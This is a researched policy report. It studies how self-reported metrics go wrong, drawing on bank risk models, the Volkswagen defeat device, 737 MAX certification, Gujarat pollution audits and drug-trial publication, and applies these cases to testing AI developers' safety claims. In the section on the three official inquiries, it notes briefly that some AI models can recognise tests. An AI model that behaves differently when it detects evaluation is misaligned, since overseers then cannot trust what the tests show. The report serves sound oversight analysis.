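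This comparison cannot show which bank was right, because the benchmark is other banks' estimates, not actual defaults. A bank with little capital may also be generally bolder, or may join only loans it considers safe. Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they compared each bank with itself over time, and when they looked only at banks that had arranged the loan and so had less freedom to stay out. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital, but Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had an incentive to settle on favorable methods.

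The American and German results disagree about whether banks understate risk more for risky or safe borrowers. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was stronger for risky borrowers. They attribute this to the capital formula, under which a bank has to cut a high estimate further to save the same amount of capital. Behn and colleagues found more under-reporting for safe borrowers and attribute it to the same formula, because a small cut saves the most capital there. The studies measure bias differently, so both results may be correct, but each gives less support to an explanation that fits either pattern.

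### Factory emissions and air monitors

The toxic-release figures that Fung and colleagues discuss come from the Toxics Release Inventory, an American register that Congress created in 1986 and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. Under the original rules, a plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds. The government defines what a plant must report, but the plant chooses among methods of calculating it. The law does not require the plant to measure what leaves its chimneys, so it may estimate the amount, for instance from how much of a chemical it bought or from a standard emission rate for its equipment.

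De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. They found that large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops at the monitors. This does not by itself prove false reporting, because a monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from plants too small to report, and its readings depend on the wind.

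De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of each first digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The researchers expected the plants' reports to show this kind of pattern where the monitor readings did. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

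The digit test cannot show how large an error is, or whether the reported figure is too high or too low. If every plant reported half its emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor leaves the pattern intact. Honest mistakes can also disrupt the pattern. According to NACWA, an association of American wastewater agencies, EPA found that some plants had reported acids as released when they had used them to neutralize wastewater and should have reported zero. Others reported nitric acid as if it were pure when they had bought it diluted. Both mistakes made the plants look more polluting than they were. They concerned water and purchases, not air, but they show how poorly some plants understood the form.

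The accuracy of self-reported lead emissions also seems to have improved over time. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to lead reports and used a rule change to compare them over time. They describe the improvement they found as a puzzle.

Evidence from the stock market, like the early promises of cuts that Fung and colleagues describe, suggests that publication led companies to pollute less. The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that companies whose shares fell most on the day of publication later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. The action cycle predicts this kind of pressure from investors. But Konar and Cohen, too, measured the reductions with the companies' own figures, so changes in reporting alone would count as improvement.

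The reported fall continued for decades. EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2018* (2020) reports that air releases fell by 56% between 2007 and 2018. Total releases fell by 9%, or by 34% without metal mining, and power companies contributed most by emitting less hydrochloric acid and other hazardous air pollutants. Much of that fall is probably real, but disclosure may not have caused it, because the federal government imposed limits on toxic emissions, including acid gases, from coal- and oil-fired power plants during the same period.

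EPA checks the reports against wastewater records, hazardous-waste shipping documents and a second register, the National Emissions Inventory. It also contacts plants whose figures are unusually large or have changed sharply. The second register is only partly independent of the reports. EPA (2019) describes work on how states and the agency use Toxics Release Inventory data to compile it. Where a figure in one register was taken from the other, a match between them is not evidence that the figure is correct.

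There is no overall estimate of the gap for this industry comparable to the €34.7 billion for German banks. The evidence suggests that some plants reported inaccurately and that releases also fell, but it does not show how much of the reported decline was due to inaccurate reporting.

### Nursing-home falls and hospital bills

Harm is easier to count in nursing homes. The US government publishes one-to-five-star quality ratings on its Care Compare website, formerly Nursing Home Compare. One of the measures behind the stars is how many long-stay residents suffer a major injury, such as a fracture, in a fall. The government defines a major injury and writes the questions, but the home fills in the answers.

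Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, checked those answers against hospital claims to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. They counted a fall only if the home had sent the resident to the hospital and taken the same resident back afterward, each within a day, so the home must have known about it. They found 150,828 such falls between 2011 and 2015, of which the homes had reported 57.5%.

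The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how often residents fell. A home's fall rate in hospital claims had a correlation of 0.22 with its published fall rate, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, and 0.05 with its overall star rating. Even in the fifth of homes with the most falls, at least three-quarters had four or five stars for quality.

Sanghavi and colleagues also examined homes' answers to a question about falls in the month before a resident arrived. Homes reported 94.3% of these falls, although they had to rely on relatives and medical records. So their reporting was more complete for falls that nobody could blame them for. For-profit homes also reported less completely than homes under other ownership.

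Carelessness could explain part of the gap. Staff may fill in admission forms more thoroughly than discharge forms, or may send a resident to the hospital without knowing that a bone is broken. Homes did report falls more reliably than they recorded that a fall had caused a major injury. But when Sanghavi and colleagues also counted reports from assessments after the resident's return, the result barely changed.

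The pattern of reporting also fits poorly with a deliberate effort to protect star ratings. Homes reported 62.9% of falls by long-stay residents but only 47.2% of falls by short-stay residents, even though only long-stay residents' falls counted toward the public measure. If protecting the ratings were the main reason for under-reporting, homes should have reported a smaller share of long-stay falls than of short-stay falls. Homes also reported falls by white residents more often (59.0%) than falls by other residents (46.4%), which the ratings do not explain. Some of the under-reporting must come from general neglect of the records.

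The gap has persisted. A follow-up study, *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023), found that homes had reported 60.0% of 98,669 serious falls among long-stay residents and 67.7% of 39,894 serious pressure ulcers. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2026), a 2025 review by the health department's inspector general, reached almost the same figure as the first study, using a sample of 42,864 falls between July 2022 and June 2023.

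Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls. A family that chose a home for its low rate may have picked one that failed to report falls. The agency that runs the ratings accepted the inspector general's recommendation to make the data complete and accurate, but has not yet carried it out.

### Incentive, intent and the step to AI

These comparisons can show that a reported figure is biased, and in the bank studies the bias was usually larger where under-reporting saved more capital. But they cannot show that the bias was intentional, because an optimistic model, a winner's curse or a neglected form can produce the same gap as a plan to mislead. Investigators need internal messages and testimony to tell these causes apart, and researchers working from statistics rarely have them.

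The studies also provide little evidence about what would have happened if somebody else had controlled the metric. The German comparison comes closest to an experiment, but banks produced all the estimates in it, and the two groups of estimates differed in whether a low figure saved the bank money. The results therefore support the premise that companies with a motive to bias their figures sometimes do so, but they do not measure how much an independent tester would improve those figures.

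The gravest AI risks have no comparable record of outcomes. A bank's VaR is tested about 250 times a year, once for each trading day, and Begley and colleagues still needed 16 banks and twelve years of data. A developer's claim that its model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon may go untested until it turns out to be false. The incentives differ too, because a lower default estimate saves a bank a calculable amount of capital, whereas a high score for dangerous capabilities can also help an AI developer's sales. The 20% figure for trading risk and the 43% figure for falls therefore don't estimate how far AI developers understate danger.

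## Official inquiries into JPMorgan, Volkswagen and the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators with legal powers can obtain internal messages and testimony that researchers working from statistics lack. Official inquiries have reconstructed how JPMorgan, Volkswagen and Boeing each reached a reassuring but wrong result.

### A new risk model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan built its own value-at-risk (VaR) models and set its own VaR limits. It published VaR at 95% confidence, so it expected to lose more than the figure on about one trading day in twenty. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its derivatives positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, a trader in the unit's London office, the "London Whale". In January 2012 the unit exceeded its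 VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the unit adopted a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed these events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). It found emails in which staff pressed for quick approval of the new model while the unit was over its limit. The breach does not fully explain the change, because work on the model had begun in 2011 and the unit already believed that the old one overstated its risk. JPMorgan's own task force found that staff copied the new model's data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their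 average, which halved the volatility it was supposed to measure. The task force thought that pressure from the unit may have made the bank's reviewers more willing to overlook the model's weaknesses.

The lower VaR allowed more trading. In the first quarter of 2012 the face value of the unit's credit derivatives grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. This growth continued despite other warnings. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's various risk limits in four months. In February another of the bank's risk measures indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, and a risk manager in the unit dismissed the figure as "garbage". The unit eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

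Investors learned of the new model only after the bank had dropped it, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale F* (Zeissler, Girardi and Metrick, 2019). On April 13, a week after the first press reports about Iksil, JPMorgan published quarterly earnings that included a VaR from the new model but did not mention the change. The chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told analysts that the positions protected the bank against a credit crisis and were "fully transparent to the regulators". Dimon agreed with an analyst who called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". Two days earlier, both men had received an analysis showing that the portfolio would lose $918 million if credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier borrowers, widened by half. A portfolio that protected the bank against a credit crisis should have made money in that case.

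On May 10 the bank published a VaR about twice as high, and Dimon explained that the bank had abandoned a model that understated the risk. He also said the portfolio had lost $2 billion since the end of March. JPMorgan's shares fell by about 9% the next day.

| VaR of the Chief Investment Office | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2012 | $66 million | $132 million |
| Average, January to March 2012 | $67 million (published April 13) | $129 million (published May 10) |

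The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, had known more than investors did. According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan left the portfolio out of much of its routine reporting to the agency but did tell it in January about the VaR breach and about a new model that would lower the figure considerably, and the agency did not follow up.

The main penalty for misleading investors did not concern the model either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the bank with misstating its results and with weak controls over how traders valued their positions, according to its *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013). Using the prices of JPMorgan's own investment bank would have added about $750 million to the unit's first-quarter losses. Senior managers knew this by late April and did not properly inform the board's audit committee.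 In its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the SEC found that the group responsible for checking those valuations was ineffective. Three other regulators settled at the same time, bringing the total to about $920 million.

In principle, the law could also have applied to JPMorgan's failure to disclose the new model. Zeissler and colleagues explain that US securities law prohibits companies from leaving out facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and that courts treat statements based on deficient management systems as reckless. An SEC rule also requires companies to explain material changes to the model behind a published VaR. But that rule covers annual and quarterly reports, not earnings releases, and the bank dropped the new model before filing the first report that would have used it.

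The subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to disclose any new model that substantially lowers their reported risk, and that regulators investigate such changes for manipulation. Supervisors ordered JPMorgan to improve how it develops and approves models. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which writes the international bank capital rules, adopted a disclosure standard for banks that use their own market-risk models. These banks still build the models, but they report how much model changes raised or lowered their risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirement depends. The standard responded to wider doubts about bank models, including those raised by statistical studies, as well as to JPMorgan's losses.

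### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators, not carmakers, decide how much pollution a new car may emit and how it is tested. The limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile for the cars in this case. In the certification test, a driver follows a published sequence of speeds while the car stands on rollers in a laboratory. Manufacturers run most of these tests themselves and submit the results to the EPA, which repeats some of the tests.

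Volkswagen submitted passing emissions results for about 482,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 and advertised the cars as clean. The results were genuine, because the cars met the limits in the laboratory. But the law also requires manufacturers to describe any software that weakens the emission controls under other conditions, and Volkswagen omitted that description from its applications.

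The EPA described the software in a notice of violation in September 2015. The engine's computer monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During an emissions test, the car runs on rollers, so the steering wheel stays nearly still while the speed follows a published sequence. When the readings fitted a test, the computer ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, which avoided drawbacks such as higher fuel use, wear on the exhaust filter or more frequent refills of the fluid that neutralizes the gases. Such a mechanism is a defeat device, which American law prohibits.

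A study of how diesel cars performed on American roads led to the discovery of the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, expected the cars to be clean because the American emissions limit was stricter than Europe's, and it hoped to hold them up as an example to European regulators. For the study, it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three cars in 2013 and drove them in cities, on highways and in the mountains.

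A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except during some uphill driving, so neither the instruments nor diesel technology in general could explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions. California's air regulator tested the same two Volkswagens in its laboratory, and both passed. The EPA later said Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

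The university published its results in May 2014 without accusing the company of anything. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled the cars to update their software. California tested them again and found that emissions on the road were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device in September 2015, after California and the EPA made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. It later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The university's measurements gave regulators a reason to question Volkswagen, but the company admitted the device because regulators could keep its new cars off the market.

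In Europe, the gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond one company. The same nonprofit reported in 2014 that 15 modern diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Some of this excess arose without illegal software, because the European laboratory test was so gentle that a manufacturer could tune a car to pass it without making the car clean in ordinary traffic. The rules also allowed emission controls to switch off where necessary to protect the engine. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that the European Commission and national governments had known about the gap for years. The Commission's researchers had measured it on the road. The committee also faulted national authorities for failing to enforce the existing ban on defeat devices.

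The European Union had been preparing an on-road test since 2011, and the scandal increased pressure to adopt a serious one. The test became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. During the test, a car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, country roads and motorways. Traffic, hills and weather vary, so software can no longer identify the test by matching a fixed sequence of speeds.

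The new test also required regulators to decide again where to set the limit. The European limit was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, but national governments at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. They justified the margin partly by the inaccuracy of portable instruments and partly by the time manufacturers needed to adapt. The multiple later fell to about 1.5, and then to 1.1 for new types of car from 2023. A separate law, in force since 2020, lets the Commission test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

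### Delegated certification of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, limits how often a failure may occur according to how much harm it could do. A "major" failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may lead to a catastrophe. The manufacturer analyzes its own design and proposes a class for each failure.

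The FAA also delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Selected employees, paid by Boeing, review evidence and approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf. Congress allows this because the FAA lacks the staff and specialized knowledge to examine every part of an airliner. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

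MCAS, one of the new systems on the aircraft, is software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS used readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when there was no need to.

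Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in a tight, high-speed turn. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The lower ratings depended on the assumption, which FAA guidance permitted, that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

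That session appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency inside the company knew. They also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training, and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid the training, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

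In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that the software could act at low speed and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change. On the day Boeing approved the change, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

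Most pilots therefore first heard of MCAS after it had contributed to a crash. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight with a faulty sensor crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then did its own risk analysis, which estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

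The House staff blamed commercial pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in that role perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had complied with the rules, which the staff took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process and that delegation was effective and worth keeping, with improvements.

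Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and supervisors may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must give the agency safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. That rule would have required the FAA itself to examine the four-second assumption.

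### Control of the definition, the test and the response

Only JPMorgan fully defined its own metric. It wrote the model, approved it, and decided when to tell investors that the model had changed. Volkswagen had no say in the US emissions limit or the sequence of speeds used in the test, but it knew both in advance and could design its cars around them. Boeing could not change the permitted failure rates, but its engineers chose the hazard class that determined which rate applied. Both manufacturers therefore had enough control to obtain a favorable result, even though outsiders had defined the metric.

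A government could therefore write a good definition of dangerous AI capability and still receive poor information if developers ran the tests themselves or knew exactly what the tests contained. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognize tests, and some AI models can do so without being programmed to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends separating the tasks. Policymakers would set clear standards for what companies publish, companies would contribute their expertise, and robust methods would be used to verify their safety claims independently. This advice draws partly on the history of consumer products and energy.

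The inquiries also suggest that better information would not have been enough. The American bank supervisor had notice of JPMorgan's new model, the European Commission had its own measurements of diesel cars on the road, and the FAA had an estimate of 15 future crashes. Each had evidence of a problem, though the bank supervisor's was incomplete, and did too little with it. American regulators acted more effectively against Volkswagen because they had an independent measurement and could refuse approval.

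An on-road study costing well under $100,000 tested three cars and provided the outside evidence against Volkswagen, which later paid billions. JPMorgan's error became visible through trading losses, and Boeing's through crashes that killed 346 people. A regulator that wants to detect understated AI risk before harm occurs needs a measurement that the company cannot anticipate, like the on-road tests with portable instruments in the Volkswagen case.

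These cases cannot show how often such regimes fail, because a bank whose new model lowered its VaR for good reasons would not prompt a Senate investigation. Knowing the outcome also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Large US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, and throughout that time manufacturers' employees approved much of the design of their aircraft on the FAA's behalf. That record does not prove that delegation is safe, since many other things contribute to aircraft safety, but anyone who cites the 737 MAX against delegation has to account for it. Known cases can also understate how often such regimes fail, because some failures go undetected. Volkswagen sold cars with its defeat device in the United States for about seven years before anyone outside the company found out, and the number of schemes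 still hidden is unknown.

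## Experiments and rule changes that moved control of the measure

Researchers can isolate the effect of controlling a metric when some companies, preferably chosen at random, lose that control and others keep it. Four economists used this approach to study factory pollution in western India.

### Pollution audits that the plants paid for

The pollution control board of Gujarat, an Indian state, regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were not working and ordered plants with high pollution potential to also submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The government set the pollution limits and the report format, so the plants controlled only who took the measurements and how much that person was paid.

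Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported. The board considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the board never followed up.

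### Four changes at 233 plants

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit these audits, most of them textile mills. They drew lots, and 233 plants moved to the new system for 2009 and 2010 while 240 stayed under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
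- **Central pay.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a fund raised for the study, whatever the report said. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, for the same pollutants and at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a check, but the visits were unannounced.
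- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, where auditors had not been told to expect it. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

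| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' excess of passes over repeat checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors passed 93% of plants for particulates (smoke and dust), but 59% of the repeat checks found levels over the limit. Auditors often chose a figure just below the limit, which was a pass but less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, though auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

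Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant in the new system than at one in the old, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

### Less pollution at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation describes how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was 0.05 and could easily have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affect the average, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the overall difference to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

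The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limits. The board threatened closure or ordered a plant's utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Truthful reports therefore seem to have changed conduct where plants had reason to fear a severe penalty.

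This experiment is the most direct evidence that moving control of the measure away from the discloser can reduce a harm as well as improve the information about it. But the audits went to a regulator that had cut off utilities at about a tenth of these plants in the year before the experiment, so the result does not show that plants would have polluted less if the same truthful reports had gone only to the public. The experiment also did not change the metric itself, since the government had chosen the pollutants and the limits all along.

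### Effects that the experiment cannot separate

The sample was too small to test random assignment, central pay, repeat checks and the accuracy bonus separately, so every plant in the new system got all of them, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the result. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of them would work alone. An auditor with higher pay but no repeat checks could take the money and keep inventing readings. If there were repeat checks but no random assignment, auditors would still win clients by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory bill cannot afford to do the job.

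There is weaker evidence on two parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although other changes at that time could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a repeat check at a plant in the old system also reported more accurately at other such plants, so the checks probably had an effect of their own.

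These distinctions mattered in practice when Gujarat adopted the reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organization that helped fund the study, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission and started only in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom. But by 2019 the board had still not introduced on-site repeat checks, and its officials examined the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

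India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not explicitly require repeat checks, though an agency must monitor auditors' performance. They also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems to conflict with random assignment. The 80% fall in false passes came from the full package, and a system with only part of it may reduce false passes much less.

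### Credit ratings after borrowers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies, which are also nominally independent, grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, often for rating the same bond. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's rating as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change of opinion at S&P would not easily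 explain why only those ratings rose.

However, Jiang and colleagues measured agreement between two agencies, not accuracy. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case charging issuers made its ratings more accurate. S&P also chose when to switch, so the change was not an experiment. Later work by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, is consistent with the 1974 result. They compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found a larger gap in ratings where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

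The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that having issuers pay for ratings gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage-based securities at the center of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies got the order broadly right, but they could have done so while rating all of the securities too generously.

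Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without the extra capital. In Gujarat, a fund with no stake in the result paid the auditors, which differs from having the other side of the market pay. The same distinction matters when deciding who should pay an AI developer's auditors.

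### Drug trials in journals and in the regulator's files

When a drug company seeks approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it has to submit all the trials it registered with the agency in support of the application, including those that failed. Traditionally, no rule required it to send all of those trials to medical journals.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials included 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and 3 were published as failures. As a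 result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared successful, compared with 38 of all 74 trials (51%) in the FDA's files.

The drugs also looked more effective in the published trials, where the overall effect was 32% larger than in all the trials the FDA had, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that, for individual drugs, the effect was between 10% and 41% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals.

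Missing trials explain part of this, and choices in the analysis explain another part. Patients often drop out of a trial because the drug does not help them or makes them ill, so leaving them out of the analysis makes the drug look better. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes another review of antidepressants, which found that published reports mostly left such patients out, but the analyses legally required for the regulator included them.

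Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had turned them down. The drugs still worked better than a placebo in the FDA's data, but by less than in the published articles. The size of the problem varies between types of drug. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same comparison for 24 trials of antipsychotics. Four were unpublished, and the published effect was only slightly larger than the one in the FDA's files, a difference that could have been due to chance.

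Companies, not the FDA, designed and paid for these trials, so a flaw in a trial would appear in both records. The FDA controlled which results it received and how companies had to analyze them. For antidepressants, that control alone reduced the apparent success rate from 94% to 51%.

### Outcomes declared in advance

A trial of a heart drug may measure many outcomes, including deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they can pick whichever favors the drug. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry that opened in 2000, made it possible to check for this, because researchers enter their main outcome there in advance.

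*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and under the old rules researchers might have presented some of those as the main result.

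Other things also changed over the same period. Standard treatment for heart disease improved, so new drugs had to improve on better care, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Large heart trials take years, so some published soon after 2000 must have begun before the registry existed. Kaplan and Irvin found that industry co-sponsorship did not account for the trend. This suggests that researchers on publicly funded trials also benefit from choosing their outcome late, but it also means that the study provides little evidence about companies in particular.

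Advance declaration lets the people who run a trial choose which outcome to measure, and only stops them from changing that choice unnoticed. It therefore transfers much less control than the change in Gujarat did, and it could be applied to AI tests before anyone agrees on a common metric.

### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

Los Angeles County's restaurant grading rule did not change who controlled the measure. County inspectors had scored kitchens for years before restaurants had to post the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect in January 1998. If an outside metric and a clear public label were enough to reduce harm, the reduction should be visible in this case.

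At first, disclosure seemed to be enough. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterward, a restaurant with an A brought in about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

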